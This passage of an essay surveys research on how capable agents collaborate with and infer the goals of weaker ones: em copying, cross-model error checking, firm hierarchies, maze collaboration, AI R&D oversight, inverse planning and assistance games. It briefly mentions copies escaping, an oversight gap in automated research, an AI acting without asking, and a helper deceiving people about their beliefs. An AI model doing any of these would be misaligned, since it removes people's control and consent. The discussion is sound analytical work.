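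Before Hanson's book, Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that copies would go further and form superorganisms, groups whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Shulman notes that people work much better when they are fresh than when they are tired or bored, so an em's owner could save its state regularly, find the moment when it was working best, and start a new copy from that moment for every short task. The owner would then delete the copy and give its hardware to the next one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Owners could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods and build the next generation from those that learned best.

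Ems that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape, so the method needs ems that don't mind deletion. Shulman thinks some people already have suitable views. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. Someone who believes this might see deleting a one-day copy as no worse than forgetting an evening.

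The same method would give a superorganism members with known aims. Its makers could put copies of a saved em through psychological tests and staged situations until they understood its loyalties. Copies might still come to want different things after different experiences, so Shulman proposes deleting each one before this happens and starting again from the saved em. He suggests that two countries that distrust each other could inspect each other's territory using teams that include copies from both sides. Resetting the copies regularly would stop them from taking secrets home.

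In the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. He thinks contracts, property and trade would provide most of the gains Shulman describes, and more cheaply. He also doubts that a mind's values can easily stay fixed while the rest of the mind adapts to its work. Copies that learn different jobs may be impossible to merge, and the single version that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. But he accepts that workers who were all copies of one highly trained em would coordinate a bit better.

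This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a partner that is a copy but also knows things the original doesn't. A copy that has spent a year on another river will have learned such things, but its aims will also have had a year to change. Deleting copies after an hour keeps their aims fixed by discarding most of their experience. Shulman allows for saving a new version after a copy has learned something important, but the makers then have to test its loyalties again.

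### Repeating each other's mistakes

Hanson expects ems to work with others as well as with their own copies. In his forecast, clans provide trust and money, while work teams combine ems with different sources of information and styles of thinking. Firms have to guard against clans favouring their own members, which could make expert advice less reliable.

Copies can also mislead each other without meaning to favour anyone. Suppose three engineers each judge correctly whether a bridge is safe 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). If they are copies that make exactly the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 90% of the time, so the two extra engineers add only false confidence. Real copies fall between these cases, since they can look at different evidence or try different methods.

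Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested how well one AI language model can detect the mistakes of another. One model answers a question, and a second model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer. At each word or piece of a word, the verifier has a probability for what should come next. Gorbett and Jana compute the verifier's perplexity, a measure of how surprising it finds the whole answer:

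perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token t | question and earlier tokens))

Here T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. A high value suggests that the answer is wrong. The test's score is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher value than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge, the verifier's perplexity scored 0.73 on average and the answering model's own perplexity scored 0.61. A copy of the answering model reading the same question and answer would compute the same probabilities, so it would also score 0.61 as a verifier of this kind. When a model is confidently wrong, it gives its wrong answer a high probability, so its perplexity is low and doesn't reveal the error. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the verifier's perplexity scored 0.62 and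 the answering model's own scored 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

The verifier didn't have to be much stronger. On MMLU, its score had no correlation with how much more accurate it was than the model it checked. Qwen-7B scored 0.90 on the answers of OLMo-7B, a model of about the same size from another family, and 0.84 on those of its own much smaller relative, Qwen-0.5B. Gorbett and Jana conclude that models from different families make different confident errors. (Models of the same size can still differ in ability: Qwen-7B answered 72% of the questions correctly and OLMo-7B 56%.)

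The result was different on TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions. Verifiers that were much more accurate than the model they checked scored 0.78 on average, and those that were slightly more accurate scored 0.59. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate, it scored 0.42, worse than guessing. A verifier of the same size may lack the same facts as the model it checks.

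Reading an answer is also a weak check. When the verifier worked out its own answer and Gorbett and Jana compared the two, the score on the arithmetic problems rose to 0.90. This takes more work because the verifier has to solve each problem again. A copy could do that too, and might sometimes avoid the original's mistake.

All these models had at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and every verifier was at least as accurate as the model it checked. So the experiments support using a different model as a checker rather than a copy, but they don't show whether a much weaker model would be good enough.

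### Passing problems up

A weaker partner can be very useful if it solves the easy problems and recognises the hard ones. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) uses this idea to explain why firms have layers. Finding the person who can solve a given problem takes effort, so production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said of his own day, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs, 2023).

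In the version of the theory that Ide and Talamàs build on, each problem has a level of difficulty, people solve the problems their knowledge covers, and helping someone takes time. Suppose each village inspector faces one problem a day and can solve 60% of problems, while a human engineer can solve 95%. Inspectors refer the problems they can't solve to the engineer, who spends a tenth of a day on each. Each inspector refers 0.4 problems a day on average, so the engineer can support 25 inspectors. More generally, if a worker solves a share z of problems and each request takes h days of the expert's time, one expert can support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers.

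The 25 inspectors and their engineer solve 25 × 0.95 = 23.75 problems a day. If all 26 worked separately, they would solve 15.95. The engineer adds 8.75 solved problems a day by taking the problems the inspectors can't solve, compared with 0.95 by working alone. If the inspectors learned to solve 80% of the problems, the engineer could support 50 inspectors.

The arithmetic assumes that inspectors know when they are stuck. If each fails to recognise a quarter of the problems that are too hard, the 25 inspectors together give 2.5 wrong answers a day that the engineer never sees. Still, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that the first empirical studies of human firms had so far confirmed many of the theory's main implications.

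This gives the weaker agent a secure role as long as the stronger one's time is scarce. The inspectors do routine work so that the engineer, who can't be in two places at once, doesn't have to. But a program that can cheaply run more copies of itself has much less reason to leave such work to others.

Ide and Talamàs analyse what happens when firms can turn computing power into AI agents that all have the same knowledge. They assume that computing power is abundant compared with human time. The outcome depends on how much the AI knows:

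- A basic AI knows as much as the people who used to do routine work, and it takes over much of that work. The best human experts turn to helping the AI agents. The least knowledgeable people lose, because they compete with AI and have to get help from less able experts. Some people in the middle move up from routine work to solving problems.
- An advanced AI knows as much as the people who used to solve the exceptions. The least knowledgeable people now bring their hard problems to the AI, and gain from its cheap advice. The least able of the former experts move down to routine work. The most knowledgeable people gain too, by using AI for the routine work beneath them.

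An AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable people most, but total output is lower than with an AI that can also do the work itself.

A weaker agent may still take the first look at a problem when the stronger one is cheap, but now to save the person's time rather than the AI's. The most knowledgeable people in this model hold their position because they know things the AI doesn't. If the AI knew more than everyone, it would have no reason to pass a problem up to a person, and a person's chance of paid work would depend on the price of labour when copies are cheap.

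That conclusion relies on ranking everyone's knowledge on a single scale. *The Turing Valley* (2024) uses two scales. Each problem has a difficulty on each scale, x₁ and x₂, and an agent with knowledge z₁ and z₂ solves it only if z₁ ≥ x₁ and z₂ ≥ x₂. People and AI may then solve problems together that neither could solve alone.

For example, suppose each bridge problem requires some knowledge of structures and some of the river, and the amounts required are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The engineer has 0.9 of the knowledge about structures and 0.3 about the river, while a villager has 0.2 and 0.8. Alone, the engineer solves 27% of the problems and the villager 16%. If they pass whole problems to each other, they solve 37% between them, which is less than the sum because they can both solve some of the same problems. If they combine their knowledge on each problem, they solve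 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. A thousand copies of the engineer would still solve only 27%, unless one of them studied the river.

### Two halves of a maze

Combining knowledge takes conversation, and AI models have been surprisingly bad at this, even with their own copies. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Each partner saw a version of the map with about half the squares hidden, and the two versions had to be combined to show the full map. The partners had to agree on every move, and could talk in any way they liked for up to 50 turns.

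Another model read each conversation and extracted the agreed route. The score was (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the best route and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stopped two steps from the end of an eight-step route would score 0.75. Davidson and colleagues also had each model solve the task alone, first with the whole map and then with both half-maps.

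About half the models solved the mazes almost perfectly with the whole map. Around a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two half-maps. Almost all did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. The drop seemed largest for distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. GPT-5-nano, for example, did much worse than GPT-5. Grok-3-mini, a small model that reportedly wasn't distilled, outperformed the larger Grok-3. A purpose-built assistant may therefore keep its maker's skill at a task but lose some of the ability to do it with a partner.

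Copies of a model can misunderstand each other even though they have the same training. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, the first gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. Neither noticed, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. Across the experiment, pairs that explicitly agreed on such conventions tended to do better. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies than between different models, but that isn't necessarily a good sign, because copies may be agreeing on a mistake.

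A strong model paired with a weak one performed worse than the strong model paired with a copy of itself, even though either partner could veto a bad move. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini together scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 spoke first, it explained how to name the squares, what it could see and what it needed to know. When it spoke second, it partly imitated its partner's looser style and planned only the next few steps.

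Mixed pairs sometimes had trouble even without a large gap in ability. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and GPT-4.1-mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. Grok-3-mini did well in mixed pairs, partly because it didn't give in to weaker partners. In one conversation, a Gemini model wrongly rejected Grok-3-mini's move. Grok-3-mini compared the two maps again and asked whether they now agreed, and the Gemini model admitted its mistake.

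Davidson and colleagues then tried changing partners partway through a maze. In one version, o3 began with a weak model, and a copy of the weak model then took o3's place. A single opening message from o3 closed much of the gap. That message couldn't have contained the whole solution, because o3 had seen only half the map. In the other version, two weak models began and o3 took over from one of them. o3's arrival helped less the longer the weak models had been talking.

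The maze results are hard to reconcile with the idea of passing exceptions up to a stronger agent. In Garicano's theory, the expert receives a hard problem as the worker found it, but in the mazes o3 received a conversation full of misunderstandings. A stronger agent with little time may do better to spend it agreeing on terms with its partners at the start of a shared project than to wait until they are in trouble. Partners can still pass exceptions up if their jobs are separate, as bridge inspections are.

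People usually begin their conversations with AI, so the weaker partner leads. Davidson and colleagues see this as a reason to teach people to use AI and to build AI that asks them what they need. But the stronger agent can speak first without choosing the aim. The o3 message settled how to refer to squares without changing the goal of the maze. Similarly, an engineer could show the villagers how to mark a flood level on a plan, as long as the plan also has room for the things they care about.

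These experiments used models from 2025 that have since been replaced by much more capable ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what today's models can do. Mazes are also far simpler than most joint work. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gap is wider in real projects, though their experiments don't test this. The more lasting finding is probably that doing a task alone and doing it with someone else are separate abilities.

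### Who does the research at AI companies

AI companies have to make similar choices about their own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The companies' own figures and statements are mostly about writing code, which is one part of designing experiments. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that AI generated half of Google's new code by early 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects his company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

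All three companies sell AI, and the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of its share of the research. A researcher who writes none of the code may still decide which experiments to run. Chan and colleagues point out that the standard tests of AI models also concentrate on software engineering. They want companies to record how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and how many AI mistakes get past human review.

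A laboratory where AI writes the code while people choose the ideas and handle exceptions looks much like Ide and Talamàs's economy with a basic AI. That division of work may not last. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

They also expect that companies could run large numbers of automated researchers in parallel, limited mainly by computing power. If these are copies of one model, a blind spot in that model could affect every experiment. A human team of the same size would probably make more mistakes, but the mistakes would be more varied, so members would be more likely to notice each other's.

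Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation might narrow this gap, because researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it, and AI agents leave detailed records of their work. But the researchers might spend that time on making AI more capable, which creates more to check. They might also lose the close knowledge of the code they need to spot errors. Companies can have other AI systems do some of the checking, but someone then has to check those systems.

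### What a weaker agent can still supply

A weaker agent may catch mistakes that copies miss. Suppose the engineer gives 10,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. A copy catches 10, because it shares most of the original's blind spots. A villager catches 40, but also objects to 2% of the correct answers, which adds 198 false alarms. If the engineer needs a minute to re-examine each of the 238 answers, it spends about six minutes per mistake found. That is well worth doing for a bridge, provided the engineer can recognise a mistake once someone points it out.

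If the engineer improves until only one answer in 10,000 is wrong, the same villager raises about 200 false alarms and has a 40% chance of catching the one mistake. The engineer now spends more than eight hours on her objections for each mistake found. The villager checks as well as before, but her objections are worth hearing only if a mistake would do serious harm or if she can learn to raise fewer false alarms. A peer with a different mind might catch as many mistakes with far fewer false alarms, so a stronger agent with such a peer would often ask it first.

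Local information stays useful for longer. A river gauge would eventually replace the villagers' memory of floods, but it wouldn't show which path the children will take once there is a bridge, or whom the village would trust to maintain it.

If the bridge is to stand on the villagers' land, no copy or peer of the engineer can consent to it for them, however well it understands bridges. Correctly predicting that they would agree isn't enough, just as a surgeon who knows her patient well still has to ask before she operates. A purpose-built assistant can't consent for them either, because its maker can train it to agree to anything.

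The villagers also have authority over the aim, and they may decide halfway through that they would rather have a ferry than a bridge. Their role in choosing the aim doesn't shrink as the engineer becomes more capable, though an engineer who didn't want to help them and had no rules to obey could build the bridge without asking.

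## Working out what a less capable agent is trying to do

The villagers may get to decide what their bridge is for, but the engineer still has to find out what they want. They can tell it some of this, though people's requests rarely cover everything, and their choices often reveal things they didn't think to mention. If the villagers carry their small children over the ford but never take a cart across, the engineer can learn something about the bridge they need. However, a less capable agent's choices also reflect its mistakes, which the engineer has to distinguish from its aims.

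### Reading a goal from a choice

*Inverse planning* means inferring an agent's goals from its actions. The observer starts with a list of possible goals and a prior for each, the probability it gives that goal before seeing the agent act. It then works out how likely an agent with each goal would be to act as this one did, and shifts its belief towards the goals that make those actions more likely.

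To do this, the observer needs a model of how agents choose. The most common one, often called the Boltzmann model, assumes that an agent picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is how much the action achieves for the agent's goal:

P(action a | goal g) = exp(β × value of a for g) / Σ exp(β × value of each available action for g)

Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of each goal:

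P(goal g | action a) = P(a | g) × P(g) / Σ P(a | each goal) × P(each goal)

The number β represents how reliably the observer thinks the agent picks the best action. If β is 0, the agent picks at random, so the observer can learn nothing about its goals from its actions. As β increases, the agent picks the best action more often. For any positive β, the agent is less likely to make a serious mistake than a minor one.

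Suppose the engineer thinks the villagers probably want the bridge to get to school (goal A, prior 0.9) but might want it to get to market (goal B, prior 0.1). The engineer shows a villager a plan with two possible sites. The upstream site is worth 1 for A and 0 for B, and the downstream site is worth 0 for A and 1 for B. The villager points to the downstream site.

If the engineer assumes that β is 5, it expects a villager who wanted A to make this choice only 0.7% of the time. The choice is e⁵ ≈ 148 times more likely under B, which outweighs the prior, so the engineer assigns B a probability of 0.94. If it assumes that β is 0.5, it expects a villager who wanted A to point to the wrong site 38% of the time. The choice is then only 1.6 times more likely under B, and the probability of A falls from 0.9 to 0.85.

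An engineer that almost never misreads a plan might assume that villagers rarely do either. If the villagers' true β, a measure of how reliably their choices follow their goals, is 0.5 because they aren't used to plans, the engineer will usually have mistaken one of their errors for a goal.

More choices would help. Suppose a villager with goal A and a β of 0.5 makes nine independent choices of this kind. An engineer that assumes a β of 5 will still favour B about 22% of the time, compared with less than 2% for one that assumes the correct β. With enough choices, both would almost certainly settle on A, because random slips cancel out. But if the villager is holding the plan upside down, she will point downstream every time. Even the engineer that assumes a β of 0.5 will then favour B after five choices and become more confident with each further choice.

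### Temptation, ignorance and short plans

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) argue in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that an observer should model particular kinds of error rather than treat all errors as random. Their example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and so makes the same mistake thousands of times. They model agents who give in to temptation or have false beliefs.

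In one example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest path, which passes a donut shop, and she goes into the donut shop instead. She can't have wanted a donut all along, because another branch was closer to where she started. Under the simple model, her route can only be explained as random error. Evans and colleagues instead assume that a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Alice then prefers the cafe while both places are some way off, but changes her mind when she reaches the donut shop. Beth has the same preferences but foresees that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

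Evans and colleagues also tested a case in which an agent chose the donut shop twice and the cafe once. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, while a version without temptation gave donuts as the preference. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe. This near-even split is weak evidence that the model is right, but it suggests that people don't just count choices.

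If the noodle shop on Beth's route was closed, she may also have made the detour because she went there without knowing this and then settled for the cafe. An observer that assumes Beth knows everything it knows would miss this possibility. A stronger agent usually knows more than its partner, so it has more opportunities to make this mistake.

Agents also fail because they don't plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studies mazes in which an agent wants one of three gems and each key opens only one door. In one maze, an agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys. After that, it can never reach the gem. An observer that judges each move by how well it serves the goal would take this as evidence that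 the agent wanted something else.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume instead that the agent looks at a limited number of possible positions, heads for a promising one, and plans again when it gets there. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and drops the ones that stop matching the agent's moves. On this model, an agent that wanted the blue gem might waste the key because it didn't plan far enough ahead.

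In a pilot study with eight people and ten routes, the model's judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average judgements. The simple model's correlation was 0.51, even though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let it use the routes in advance to help with its calculations. When five people controlled the agent, the new model identified the right gem 79% of the time after seeing three-quarters of a route. The new model was also faster, because imitating a short-sighted planner took about three seconds. The simple model requires calculating how good every move is for every goal, which took almost an hour of preparation for the mazes.

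The simple model also ignores how hard a good option is to find. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) imagine an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When the walls make the route to the orange star harder to work out, without making it longer, the agent goes to the blue star. Jacob and colleagues infer the agent's goal together with its *inference budget*, the number of steps of thinking it does before acting. An observer that knew the budget could help by pointing out the first turn towards the orange star, whereas one using the simple model might bring the agent the blue star.

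In simulated mazes, their model correctly predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the simple model. Jacob and colleagues generated these moves with their own model, so the result mainly shows that the method can recover a budget if there is one. With human chess players, their model predicted 44.2% of moves, only slightly more than the 43.8% for a rival method that also simulated a search through possible moves. But the inferred budgets increased with the players' ratings and with the time they had for each move, so the budgets probably measure how much people think.

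Each of these models covers only the kinds of error its designers thought of. An observer may mistake any other kind of error for a goal, as the engineer did with the upside-down plan. A very capable observer might hope to learn both the goals and the errors from a large amount of behaviour, without starting from a list of error types.

### Why more watching doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't work out a person's preferences from her behaviour alone. They describe her by a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives the value to her of each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all her biases and mistakes. They assume that the observer knows her behaviour, π, perfectly, including what she would do in situations that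 haven't come up. But the observer knows nothing else about her, so every pair for which p(R) = π fits equally well.

Even so, every possible reward function fits the behaviour if we combine it with a suitable planner. Villagers who walk to school every morning may want to get there and be good at it, or they may want to stay away and be consistently bad at it. In the example with two sites, a villager with goal B and a β of −5 reliably picks the site that is worse for her goal. She makes exactly the same choices as a villager with goal A and a β of 5, so we could not tell them apart by observing more choices.

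It's natural to reply that the second explanation is absurd and that we should prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. By this measure, the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because a program can reverse both the planner and the reward function by adding two minus signs. Three other explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour could be:

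- The person wants nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in every situation, and always does what she most wants.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does in every situation, and always does what she least wants.

Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour, and any explanation has to contain that description in some form. The proof applies to any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a function, can be written in a short program.

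Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't prove, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than these three because it has to specify every bias in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Even if they are wrong, preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, since the reversed explanation is as simple as the sensible one.

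Observers therefore need assumptions that they can't learn from behaviour alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. Assuming that β is positive, so that people tend to choose what serves their goals, rules out the reversed villager but not a person who wants to do exactly what she does, mistakes included. To exclude her, an observer might assume that people's goals concern results, such as getting to school, that people make fewer mistakes when they have more time, or that they usually mean it when they say they regret something. The models of temptation and short plans avoid the theorem because their lists of possible goals and errors already contain assumptions like these.

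Another way to break the tie is to look at how a person reaches her decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who can beat her hand only with one particular pair of cards but is playing very confidently. She stays in the game. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have decided from his confidence that she probably will. An observer that could see which calculation she had made would know which she wanted. But it would first have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's confidence, and this takes assumptions too.

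Greater capability alone doesn't break the tie, because the theorem holds even for an observer with perfect knowledge of behaviour and unlimited computing power. Using the right assumptions doesn't take great capability either. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, 18-month-old infants offer to help adults whose plans they have seen fail. The infants seem to take a failed attempt as a sign of what the adult wanted.

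A very capable system could probably learn which assumptions people make about each other, because novels and court judgments are full of examples. Experiments would have to show how accurately today's AI models do this. A very capable system also has to use these assumptions when it decides how to help, and it could predict that people would call an action a mistake without treating the action as one. Whether it treats the action as a mistake depends on how its designers built and trained it.

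The theorem needn't worry people who want to help their neighbours, since they mostly share the same assumptions. The danger is greater for an observer whose assumptions differ slightly. It could be wrong about what the villagers want and still predict everything they do, so it would never discover the mistake by checking its predictions.

### Assistance games

A helper can also ask questions, try things out and let its partner teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now often call an *assistance game*. Only the person knows the goal, θ, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible goal. At each step, both see the state of the world, s, and choose an action. They then receive the same reward, R(s, person's action, robot's action; θ), which depends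 on the person's goal.

The robot and the person share the reward, so the robot has a reason to find out the goal and the person has a reason to teach it. The robot doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it makes her coffee but doesn't want any itself. It might ask her what a button on the coffee machine is for, or make a bad cup so that she can correct it.

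*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes an example in which a robot is much more productive than a person. The person can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches her and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that she prefers them and makes 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 ≈ 46.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total value is 51. Her two items are worth little compared with the robot's output, but they determine what it makes. A weaker partner may therefore do best by showing a productive helper what it wants, even if it does its own part of the work less well.

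Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in simulations, where one program guided a robot around a grid with areas of different value. The robot learned more about the goal when the teacher visited several valuable areas than when the teacher went straight to the best one and stayed there. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) shows that a helper can learn the goal efficiently, even from an imperfect partner, if its own actions change the partner's situation enough. For example, the engineer could lay planks across the river at one site and then the other, and see how the villagers' journeys change.

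Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when the helper asks questions or is taught, because answers and lessons are behaviour too. The helper still has to assume something about how they relate to the goal, and a productive helper can do a lot of damage if it assumes the wrong thing. Suppose the person in the office much prefers paperclips (θ = 0.9), but makes two staples because she can't work the paperclip machine. A robot that doesn't know this makes 90 staples, which are worth 9 to her, when 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. She loses 1.6 directly because she can't work the machine, and another 72 because the robot misunderstands what she wants.

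Expecting too much of the person can also make it harder for her to teach. In another simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to perfect the robot expected its teacher's behaviour to be, and the robot did best with an intermediate value. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfection, the teacher couldn't show which goal was right, because many goals led to the same best route.

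A helper may also never have considered the true goal. Bayes' rule can't raise a goal's probability if it starts at zero, so if the engineer has never considered that people fish from bridges, it will find another explanation for the villagers' interest in deep water. One remedy is to consider many more goals. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer, while its own has about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes an observer that comes up with new goals as it watches. If someone is spelling a word with a tower of letter blocks and puts *i* on *n*, the observer considers "pink", and if the next move puts *t* on *p*, it looks for another word. Both methods make the helper less likely to overlook the true goal, but only if the goal is of a kind they allow for.

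Greater capability helps with the calculations. To play an assistance game perfectly, the helper has to plan for everything it might learn, which is usually too much to compute while it is helping someone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves the game exactly when a single step can remove the helper's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated games and gives efficient algorithms that, in the long run, achieve at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best joint strategy's reward. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which is widely believed to be false. This limit applies to the worst case, so a helper may do much better with an ordinary partner.

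### Aims with no exact match

So far, the engineer has had a concept for everything the villagers might want, such as a school or a market. Suppose they also want the bridge not to anger the spirit of the river. Nothing in the engineer's understanding of the river corresponds to the spirit.

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes this difficulty in a forum post, *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly care about things, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, that they infer from what they see and hear. Wentworth calls these latent variables in a person's model of the world. People also want these things to actually be a certain way, not just to believe that they are. This makes sense when someone wants her friends to be happy. But if she wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it's unclear what a helper should do.

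Wentworth describes the helper as facing a dilemma. If the engineer adopts the villagers' picture of the world, it will make worse predictions, and the bridge might fall. If it keeps its own picture, part of the villagers' aim has no meaning in it. The engineer could try to make the villagers believe that the spirit is content, but the easiest way to do that might be to deceive them.

An AI that aims at people's beliefs runs into trouble even when their concepts are sound. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She gives a low rank to worlds where she notices mass graves, but not to worlds where the pictures happen to leave out the killings. The AI may conclude that she wants massacres kept out of the news. It could ask her to rank its possible actions instead, but she can't foresee all their effects, and some may involve things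 she has no concept of, as genetic engineering might have been for someone who lived before modern science.

Wentworth's argument assumes a person who reasons perfectly within her own picture of the world, so it doesn't depend on people making mistakes. He also points out that some of her values never affect her choices. For example, she may want people she'll never meet to be happy. de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, agrees that people care about far more than their actions can show, and proposes that a helper could use the structure of human values to predict the rest. That structure would be another thing the helper has to assume.

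Many concepts carry over. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and anyone who examines one tree learns something about the others. Wentworth thinks even an alien with a completely different picture of the world could recognise the pattern, because it is useful for making predictions. The villagers' concepts of a child, a flood and a river probably carry over too.

Other concepts match several things at once. Suppose the villagers want the building work to leave their water clean. To them, clean water is clear and doesn't make anyone ill. The engineer knows that clear water can carry bacteria and that muddy water can be harmless, which the villagers don't know until it explains. But the engineer can't work out from this whether the villagers care more about clarity or safety, and they may never have had to choose.

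The engineer can ask about the spirit in the same way. If the villagers say that blocking the fish or casting a shadow on the burial ground would anger the spirit, the engineer can avoid both without believing in it. If they can't give reasons, the engineer could guess what they would want if they knew what it knows, but it might replace their aim with its own. It would be safer to find several sites where a bridge would stand and let the village elders choose among them.

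## How well capable AI models represent less capable minds

The engineer's guesses about what the villagers want depend on its picture of how they think, including the mistakes they make. If greater capability brought this kind of understanding, more capable AI models should be better at predicting what a beginner will do and at playing one. They often are, but they still tend to treat people as more competent or rational than they are, and giving a model more time to reason rarely helps.

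### Being wrong in the right way

Raphael, an imaginary third-grade pupil, calculates 325 − 74 as 351 instead of 251. In each column he takes the smaller digit from the larger, so he gets 5 − 4 = 1, 7 − 2 = 5 and 3 − 0 = 3.

A model that was simply worse at arithmetic couldn't play Raphael. It might answer "I don't know" or give wrong answers at random, whereas Raphael takes 30 from 325 and gets 315 every time. He gets 365 − 24 right, since no column requires borrowing, and he has memorised that 18 − 9 = 9. A model that plays him has to apply his faulty rule wherever he would and use the correct facts wherever he knows them. It also has to leave out that 351 is more than he started with.

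Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call this difficulty the *competence paradox*, because developers train a model to be broadly capable and then ask it to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. They argue that a language model can't "unknow" an expert's method, so its imitation of a novice always shows traces of it. Older programs for simulating pupils avoided the problem because they contained only explicit rules, including faulty ones like Raphael's. But people had to write the rules by hand, and the approach didn't extend well to subjects without clear procedures.

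Yuan and colleagues offer an analysis rather than an experiment, and their claim about unknowing may prove less than it seems to. A teacher who knows how to borrow can still predict that Raphael will answer 315. So someone who knows the right method can still do the imitation, though it may be hard to sustain.

### Simulated pupils who know too much

Raphael is one of three simulated pupils in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026). Teachers and trainee teachers used the pupils to practise drawing out a child's thinking. The others were Cecilia, a first-grader who adds by drawing circles and counting on from the first number, and Caleb, a fifth-grader who insists on testing all five properties of a mystery powder before he names it. OpenAI's GPT-4o played Cecilia, and its later GPT-5.3-chat played Raphael and Caleb. The models' instructions listed what each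 pupil knew and which misconceptions to maintain.

Xu and colleagues examined 130 conversations containing 3,339 replies by the simulated pupils, in which human annotators had found 488 violations of the pupils' profiles. In one, a teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325, and Raphael, one of the pupils, correctly answered 295. In another, he explained exactly what was wrong with his own method. Both are examples of *competence leakage*, in which a capable model shows knowledge or reasoning that the person it simulates wouldn't have.

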